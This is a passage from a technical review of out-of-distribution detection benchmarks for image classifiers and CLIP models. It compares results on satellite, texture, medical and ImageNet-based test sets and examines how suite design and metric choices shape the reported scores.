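Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested detectors on satellite and texture images, with both close and distant outliers. They listed 19 of the 38 classes in PatternNet, a satellite collection, and 23 of the 47 in DTD, a texture collection, and used the remaining classes in each as close outliers. The distant outliers included handwritten digits, house numbers and ordinary photographs. The table gives AUROC in percent.

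| Model and detector | Satellite, close | Satellite, distant | Texture, close | Texture, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, MCM | 71.85 | 86.81 | 61.84 | 86.91 |
| ViT-B/16, NegLabel | 65.85 | 98.49 | 55.03 | 90.67 |
| ViT-L/14, MCM | 81.29 | 94.50 | 65.87 | 92.78 |
| ViT-L/14, NegLabel | 74.15 | 98.80 | 63.69 | 91.67 |

With ViT-B/16, MCM's gap is 15 points on satellite images and 25 on textures, compared with 22 on ImageNet-1K. NegLabel's gap is 33 points on satellite images and 36 on textures. Its negative labels helped detect both close and distant outliers on ImageNet-1K, but on satellite images and textures they make detection of close outliers worse with every CLIP model tested. The larger model raises both detectors' scores on close satellite classes by 8 to 9 points. On close textures, it raises NegLabel's score by 9 points but MCM's by only 4.

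CLIP's poor recognition of the listed classes explains much of the satellite result. Zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/16 correctly classified 70.1% of satellite images from these classes, while a ResNet-18 trained on them reached 99.8%. With each model's largest softmax probability as the outlier score, AUROC on close outliers was 72.5% for CLIP and 94.9% for the ResNet-18. A small network trained on overhead images can therefore separate these classes well.

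On textures, the ResNet-18 classified 79.5% of pictures correctly, while CLIP, a much larger model, classified 55.8% correctly. The ResNet-18 again did better on close outliers, with an AUROC of 71.5% against 59.6%. On handwritten digits, the two were less than a point apart. The ResNet-18 started from ImageNet weights, so textures were not its only training data.

Ambiguous labels may account for part of that advantage. The texture list includes "polka-dotted" and "striped", while "dotted", "lined" and "banded" are outliers. These words overlap in ordinary use, so some outliers could fit a listed name. A trained classifier can learn how the collection's makers used each label, but zero-shot CLIP relies only on the words.

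### Medical images

In a study presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025, Ju, Zhou and colleagues, in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested general and specialised image-text models in three fields. Each test has two listed classes:

| Field | Listed classes | Close outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | Normal, diabetic retinopathy | Glaucoma, age-related macular degeneration |
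| Lung tissue | Benign, adenocarcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma |
| Chest X-rays | Normal, pneumonia | COVID-19 pneumonia |

The distant outliers are 300 ImageNet photographs. Ju and colleagues also count images of listed diseases as outliers if they are a different kind of image, such as an ultra-wide-field photograph of diabetic retinopathy. They call the whole test "full-spectrum", but in the full-spectrum tests described earlier, a detector should accept such images. The comparison below leaves these images out.

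Another problem with the chest test is that COVID-19 pneumonia is a form of pneumonia, so a detector that accepts it could be right. By the standards applied to ImageNet test sets, this overlap would be categorical contamination.

The eye results show both kinds of failure. All figures are AUROC in percent, and the recognition column measures how well each model distinguishes the two listed classes.

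| Model | Recognition | Close outliers | Distant outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (Meta's version) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 99.8 |
| PMC-CLIP | 52.4 | 47.0 | 81.0 |
| BioMedCLIP | 68.1 | 46.0 | 22.1 |
| UniMedCLIP | 79.6 | 69.2 | 82.8 |
| FLAIR (trained for eye images) | 94.3 | 53.9 | 76.4 |

CLIP can't tell a healthy eye from a diseased one, yet it rejects everyday photographs almost perfectly. A model can therefore detect distant outliers well without recognising any of the listed classes. FLAIR recognises the two listed classes very well but is close to chance at detecting other eye diseases as outliers, which is a novelty failure.

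The short list probably makes this worse. As with the dog-and-vehicle list, a picture of glaucoma can score highly because it looks much more like "diabetic retinopathy" than "normal", even if it fits neither name well. Everyday photographs can cause the same problem. Ju and colleagues found that some medical models put nearly all of them in one class with high confidence.

#### More detailed prompts

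Ju and colleagues tried to improve detection by describing the listed diseases in more detail. They used ChatGPT-4o to write prompts at several levels, covering the type of image, the part of the body and visible signs such as bleeding in the retina. These "hierarchical prompts" do not add names for unknown diseases.

| Model and field | Close, simple prompts | Close, hierarchical | Distant, simple prompts | Distant, hierarchical |
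|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR, eye | 53.9 | 66.7 | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| UniMedCLIP, chest | 53.7 | 71.1 | 62.9 | 35.1 |
| QuiltNet, lung tissue | 55.9 | 63.0 | 51.9 | 59.3 |

The prompts improve results on close outliers by 7 to 17 points, but they make UniMedCLIP much worse at rejecting everyday photographs. The eye result is the most reliable of the three. For the other two models, a chart in the same paper gives higher results on close outliers with what appears to be the same simple method (63.0% for UniMedCLIP and 74.4% for QuiltNet). If those figures are correct, the prompts improve detection on chest X-rays by only 8 points and make it worse on lung tissue.

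### Have later studies confirmed the medical results?

*PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) repeats the eye figures but probably doesn't confirm them independently. It uses the same benchmark with 150 distant outliers instead of 300, yet its results for MCM, with and without hierarchical prompts, match those of Ju and colleagues to the first decimal. Identical figures are unlikely with different samples, so the baselines may have been copied from the earlier paper. *PROTON*'s own method compares each picture with earlier test pictures that the model classified confidently, and raises AUROC on close eye diseases from 53.9% to 62.7%.

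*CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful check with different chest X-rays. The listed classes are again normal and pneumonia, but the close outliers show other chest findings, which avoids the overlap with COVID-19 pneumonia. With UniMedCLIP and two prompts, MCM's AUROC on these outliers was 54.2%, near the 53.7% in the earlier table. With eight prompts it was still 54.2%, although AUROC on everyday photographs rose from 27.6% to 84.6%. The weakness on close outliers therefore appeared again, but this time more detailed prompts did not reduce it. The number of prompt levels and the outliers differ between the studies, so this is not an exact replication.

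Islam and colleagues also tested scores that use image features more directly. One ignores text and measures how far a picture's features lie from those of unlabelled ID pictures. With UniMedCLIP, it reached 62.0% on the close chest outliers and 100% on everyday photographs. Their own method, which combines image features with the responses to each prompt, reached at most 66.4% on the close outliers. Not relying on a single text score therefore helps, but most of the gap between near and far outliers remains.

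The gains were larger on tissue slides and brain scans, where differences in image style may have helped. On MIDOG, a collection of tissue slides, the image-only score reached an AUROC of 80.5% on close outliers, compared with 47.3% for MCM. But those outliers differ in how the slides were made as well as in cell type. On brain scans, the combined method reached almost 100%. The healthy scans came from one collection and the tumour scans from another, so a detector could separate them by recognising the collection, without recognising a tumour.

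## What do benchmark suites reward?

A detector can score higher on a benchmark suite because it rejects more unknown classes. Its score also depends on decisions about the suite, such as which test sets count as near, how much weight each set gets, and whether the detector should accept ID pictures that the model misclassifies. Some of these decisions change a reported score by more than 10 points.

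### How OpenOOD v1.5 works

Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 because results were hard to compare. They surveyed more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pairing of in-distribution datasets with outlier datasets. Several papers also used outliers with obvious image artifacts, which make detection trivial.

The suite contains six benchmarks. Four use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 or ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, and two full-spectrum versions add ImageNet images in altered styles. Each benchmark has fixed groups of near and far outlier datasets. For ImageNet-1K, SSB-hard and NINCO are near, while iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far. The suite covers 40 methods, including scores for already trained classifiers, special training procedures and data augmentation.

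OpenOOD v1.5 also standardised two rules. First, developers must tune their settings on separate validation outliers, whereas many earlier papers tuned on the test outliers. Second, if a method trains on outliers, the classes of those outliers must not appear among the test outliers. The first version of OpenOOD broke the second rule, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

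Even under the same rules, no method was best on every benchmark. The table shows AUROC in percent for five scores, using a supervised ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a supervised ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| KNN | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
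| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 | 57.55 | 72.96 | 90.25 |

ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet-1K but trails the softmax baseline by about 12 points on CIFAR-10. GradNorm, which scores a picture by the size of the network's gradients, is close to chance on CIFAR-10 but beats the baseline by 5 points on distant ImageNet outliers. ASH and ReAct also do much worse on vision transformers than on the ResNet-50.

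Changing how a network is trained can make more difference than changing the detection score. On outliers that resemble ImageNet classes, switching the score from MSP to ASH adds about 2 points. Retraining the network with AugMix, a form of data augmentation, adds another 4.

### What counts as near?

Li and colleagues list iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near, but OpenOOD counts both as far. The table shows how much this difference affects the near-group average, using FPR@95 figures that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured with eight image-text models. It gives the average first for SSB-hard and NINCO alone, then with iNaturalist and OpenImage-O added.

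| Added names | Two near sets | Four near sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 69.6 | 56.5 |
| WordNet | 53.6 | 34.5 |
| Siblings | 56.1 | 52.1 |

MCM's error on "near" outliers falls by 13 points, even though the detectors and pictures are the same. The WordNet list's lead over the sibling list grows from 2.5 points to almost 18, because WordNet names remove nearly all the errors on iNaturalist.

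Neither grouping is clearly wrong. Li and colleagues base theirs on similarity in meaning, and plants share a broad category with the many animals in ImageNet-1K. OpenImage-O is a mixed collection, so a single near or far label can hardly fit all its pictures. OpenOOD itself groups outliers by content for CIFAR, with pictures of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far, but by measured difficulty for ImageNet.

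*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* uses a third definition. It measures how far each outlier dataset lies from the ID images and class names in CIFAR-10 or another ID dataset, using CLIP's embedding space, and then clusters the outlier datasets into near, middle and far groups. When CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, photographs of house numbers fall in the middle group, and textures and scenes fall in the far group. These positions are swapped when the ID dataset is TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The grouping method is reproducible, but the distances also reflect style. Using the groups to test a CLIP detector would be partly circular, as with IS-OOD.

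### Averages can reverse a ranking

Pooling pictures favours whichever detector does better on the largest set. In an invented example, detector A has an AUROC of 60% on SSB-hard and 85% on NINCO, and detector B has 64% and 75%. With equal weights, A leads by 72.5% to 69.5%. Pooling the sets gives SSB-hard about eight times the weight of NINCO, so B leads by 65.2% to 62.7%.

OpenOOD avoids this by giving each set in a group equal weight. But some papers average across the near and far groups. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) proposes a detector that checks whether the objects in a picture usually occur together. The paper gives separate results for each test set in its main comparison, but averages over all sets when testing which parts of the method help. Three of OpenOOD's five ImageNet sets are far, so a component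 that gains 3 points on each far set and loses 2 on each near set would raise the overall average by 1 point.

The same paper describes ImageNet-200 as the first 200 classes of ImageNet-1K, which are all animals. Zhang and colleagues define it as the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, which also include many objects. The first description may be a mistake, but if it isn't, two class lists share one name.

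An average within a single test set can hide just as much. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, for a pretrained ViT on NINCO, the largest raw output gave a much lower average error than MSP. It was no better on the classes where both scores did badly, so its advantage came mainly from the easier classes. They recommend plotting the share of classes on which a detector's error stays below each value. The area above that curve equals the average error, so readers can see whether a gain comes from the hard classes or the easy ones.

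### Nearly solved test sets

When most detectors do well on a test set, small differences decide the ranking, and these may not reflect better detection. NegLabel accepts about 190 of iNaturalist's 10,000 plant pictures (1.9%). At the contamination rate in the audit, roughly 250 of the 10,000 show a listed class and should be accepted. A detector that scores better than NegLabel here might just be rejecting more of those 250.

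Results on distant outliers are still informative. Zhang and colleagues found that, across methods on ImageNet-1K, scores on close outliers tend to rise with scores on distant ones, but more slowly. They suggest this is partly because developers mostly designed and tested their methods with distant outliers. There are exceptions, such as KNN, which in the first table above beats MSP by 5 points on distant ImageNet outliers but loses to it by 5 on close ones.

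A method can also score almost perfectly on a benchmark because its training data resembles the test data. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to spread its confidence evenly over all classes on example outliers. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that it was almost perfect on the usual CIFAR-10 test sets but performed poorly on larger benchmarks. They largely attribute the CIFAR-10 results to training outliers whose features overlap with those of the test outliers.

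OpenOOD's results fit this explanation. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, Outlier Exposure reached 88.30% AUROC on near outliers, 7 points above scoring by the largest raw output. Its training outliers resembled one of the two near test sets but shared no classes with it. On far outliers, which its training outliers did not resemble, it scored 81.41%, slightly below KNN. Requiring separate classes therefore does not fully remove the advantage of training on outliers that resemble the test set. CLIP detectors could gain a similar advantage from a negative list that contains the names of test classes.

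### ImageNet-O and the mistakes of one model

ImageNet-O contains 2,000 pictures selected using a ResNet-50 trained on 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes. The pictures come from other ImageNet-21K classes, and the network gave each one a confident but necessarily wrong label. This selection produces hard outliers, but it also biases the test against the network used to select them.

Suppose a ResNet-50 and another model each accept 20% of outliers, and their mistakes are independent. If a test set keeps only the outliers that the ResNet-50 accepts, the ResNet-50's error rises to 100% while the other model's stays at 20%. The two models are equally good, but the test shows a difference of 80 points. Real models share some of their mistakes, so the actual effect is smaller.

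Galil and colleagues found this pattern among their 525 classifiers. The ResNet-50 did worst on ImageNet-O, and many of the others did quite well. If a CLIP detector beats a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, part of its lead may come from how the images were selected. This bias matters less when all the detectors being compared use the same CLIP model.

Their own severity levels, which are tailored to each model and score, avoid this bias.

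### Choosing settings with the wrong outliers

OpenOOD keeps tuning data separate from test data, but its tuning outliers for ImageNet are 1,763 pictures from OpenImage-O, which the benchmark classifies as far outliers. If a setting improves rejection of far outliers but worsens rejection of near ones, this procedure will select it.

The best settings can depend on how difficult the outliers are to detect. Galil and colleagues compared the softmax score with ODIN, which rescales the network's outputs and slightly alters the image before scoring it. For one large ViT, ODIN improved AUROC by 0.4% at the easiest level and 9% at the hardest. With other models, ODIN's effect got worse as difficulty increased. Tuning on easy outliers would miss much of the benefit for the ViT and could hide the harm to the other models.

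Choosing the best score after seeing the test results can also make it look better than it is. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, an error rate near 64% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If 21 equally good scores had independent measurement errors, the best of them would look about 3.5 points better than it really is. The actual bias is probably smaller, because scores computed on the same pictures are far from independent. But even if the bias is small, a user could get this result only by knowing in advance which score would do best.

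*A Systematic Analysis* ranks the methods in each experiment, tests whether their average ranks differ, and groups those it cannot distinguish statistically instead of naming a single winner. On a fine-tuned ViT, the groups were largest for near outliers, so ranking first there was least informative. The study tested no CLIP detectors, but its procedure would suit them well because their order changes so much between near-outlier test sets.

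### Should a detector find new classes or wrong answers?

The usual AUROC treats every ID image as one the detector should accept, even if the classifier mislabels it. This is the target for new-class detection. In failure detection, the detector should accept only correctly classified images and reject both misclassified ID images and outliers.

Yang and colleagues found that two scores can swap ranks depending on whether the benchmark tests new-class detection or failure detection. With ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, the AUROC of Max-Logit, the largest raw output, was 0.7 points above MSP's at new-class detection but 2.8 points below it at failure detection. When they compared how the two scores ranked individual pictures, they found that Max-Logit ranked misclassified ID pictures higher than MSP did but did not rank the new classes any lower.

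The following invented example has three correctly classified pictures, one misclassified picture and two outliers, ordered from the highest score to the lowest.

| Position | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Outlier | Misclassified |
| 4 | Correct | Outlier |
| 5 | Outlier | Correct |
| 6 | Misclassified | Outlier |

B ranks the misclassified picture third instead of last and otherwise keeps A's order. For new-class detection, A ranks the ID picture above the outlier in 5 of the 8 pairs, and B does so in 7. AUROC rises from 62.5% to 87.5%, although B separates the correctly classified pictures from the outliers no better than A. For failure detection, A ranks the correctly classified picture first in 8 of 9 pairs and B in 7, so AUROC falls from 89% to 78%.

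New-class detection is the better target for someone who wants to find new things. A biologist looking for unlisted species gains nothing from a list of known species that the classifier has misclassified. The target is also the same for every model, because it depends only on the labels.

The case for failure detection is strong where safety matters, because a wrong label can do the same damage whether the object was unlisted or the model misread a familiar one. Yang and colleagues note that earlier papers often justified new-class detection by the need to prevent failures, though those papers' benchmarks did not directly measure failures. On all five of the team's failure tests, plain MSP beat every newer score, by 0.8 to 4.4 points.

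But a failure-detection score combines two abilities. A detector could do well by catching ordinary mistakes while accepting most pictures from new classes, and the mistakes differ from model to model. *A Systematic Analysis* therefore leaves misclassified ID pictures out of its outlier-detection score and tests the detection of ordinary mistakes separately. In the example, both detectors would then rank the correctly classified picture first in 5 of 6 pairs and score 83%.

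The choice probably matters more for zero-shot CLIP than for the networks that Yang and colleagues tested, because CLIP misclassifies about a third of ImageNet-1K images.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict detection?

More accurate classifiers usually detect outliers better. Zhang and colleagues cite Vaze and colleagues (2022) for this link, and Galil and colleagues measured it across their 525 models. The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, it was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the difficulty level.

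This drop does not necessarily mean that accuracy matters less for good models. A correlation shrinks when the models in a comparison become more alike. If $r$ is the correlation over all models and $u$ is the spread of accuracy in the subgroup as a fraction of the full spread, the expected correlation is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

For normally distributed accuracies, the spread within the top fifth is about 0.47 times the full spread. With $r$ at 0.65, the formula gives 0.37, which is within the measured range, so the narrower spread of accuracies could explain the whole drop. This calculation is unpublished, and it is rough because the formula is for ordinary correlations and real accuracies are not normally distributed.

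As the calculation for satellite images illustrated, misclassified ID pictures can also lower AUROC by themselves, which may account for part of the link.

Another measure, how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes, was more useful for predicting outlier detection among the best models. Galil and colleagues found that its correlation with outlier detection was 0.4 to 0.5 across all models and 0.54 to 0.77 in the top fifth.

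A model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it detects outliers when the detection score changes too. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that MSP's average error generally fell as model accuracy rose. When they used the best score for each model, this relationship disappeared, and all the models trained only on ImageNet-1K detected outliers about equally well. Zhang and colleagues similarly found no clear advantage for two vision transformers over a ResNet-50, although the transformers were about 5 points more accurate. They suspect that most scores suit ResNets better.

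### Blank pictures as a minimum test

A detector that does well on difficult photographs may still accept a black image. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore supply 17 "unit tests" with NINCO. Each contains 400 simple artificial pictures of one kind, such as plain black, white or grey images, which a broken or covered camera could produce. They suggest that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the pictures. They count the failures separately because an average over many classes would hide them.

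ViM, the Mahalanobis score and the relative Mahalanobis score are strong detectors, but each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 models. The relative version was still among the most reliable scores on NINCO's photographs. On a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while plain MSP rejected all of them.

These tests reveal almost nothing about close classes, so passing them is only a minimum requirement for use with a real camera.

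### Which conclusions each suite supports

The table assumes ImageNet-1K as the source of the ID classes.

| Suite | What it isolates | What it confounds or leaves out | What a good score permits one to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures | Broadly different content | Mixes new classes with new photo sources; Places and Textures show many listed classes | The detector rejects most clearly unrelated pictures |
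| OpenOOD v1.5, near | Outliers that earlier detectors found hard | Mixes closeness with difficulty; SSB-hard shows many listed classes | The detector improves on earlier ones where they were weak |
| OpenOOD v1.5, full-spectrum | Acceptance of listed classes in new styles | Only the ID pictures change style | The detector does not reject pictures merely for an unusual style |
| ImageNet-O | Outliers that fool a ResNet-50 | Mixes general difficulty with one model's mistakes | The detector avoids many of that model's mistakes |
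| Severity levels | Difficulty for one model and score | Hard classes may not be close, and some show listed objects | The model copes with the classes that confuse it most |
| NINCO | Hand-checked pictures of difficult classes | Only 64 chosen classes, mostly from other photo sources | The detector rejects many of these classes; results per class show which |
| ImageNet-OOD | New classes in nearly unchanged styles | Almost no living things | The detector recognises new kinds of objects without much help from style |
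| ImageNet-X | Related classes from one photo collection | A shorter list, and some outliers without a listed sibling | The detector separates related classes when it has 500 names |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Outliers from the ID collection itself | Pictures that fooled human checkers, limited to objects that annotators could name | The detector can catch mistakes that people made when labelling |
| NINCO unit tests | Simple artificial pictures | No photographs and no close classes | The detector is unlikely to accept a blank camera image |
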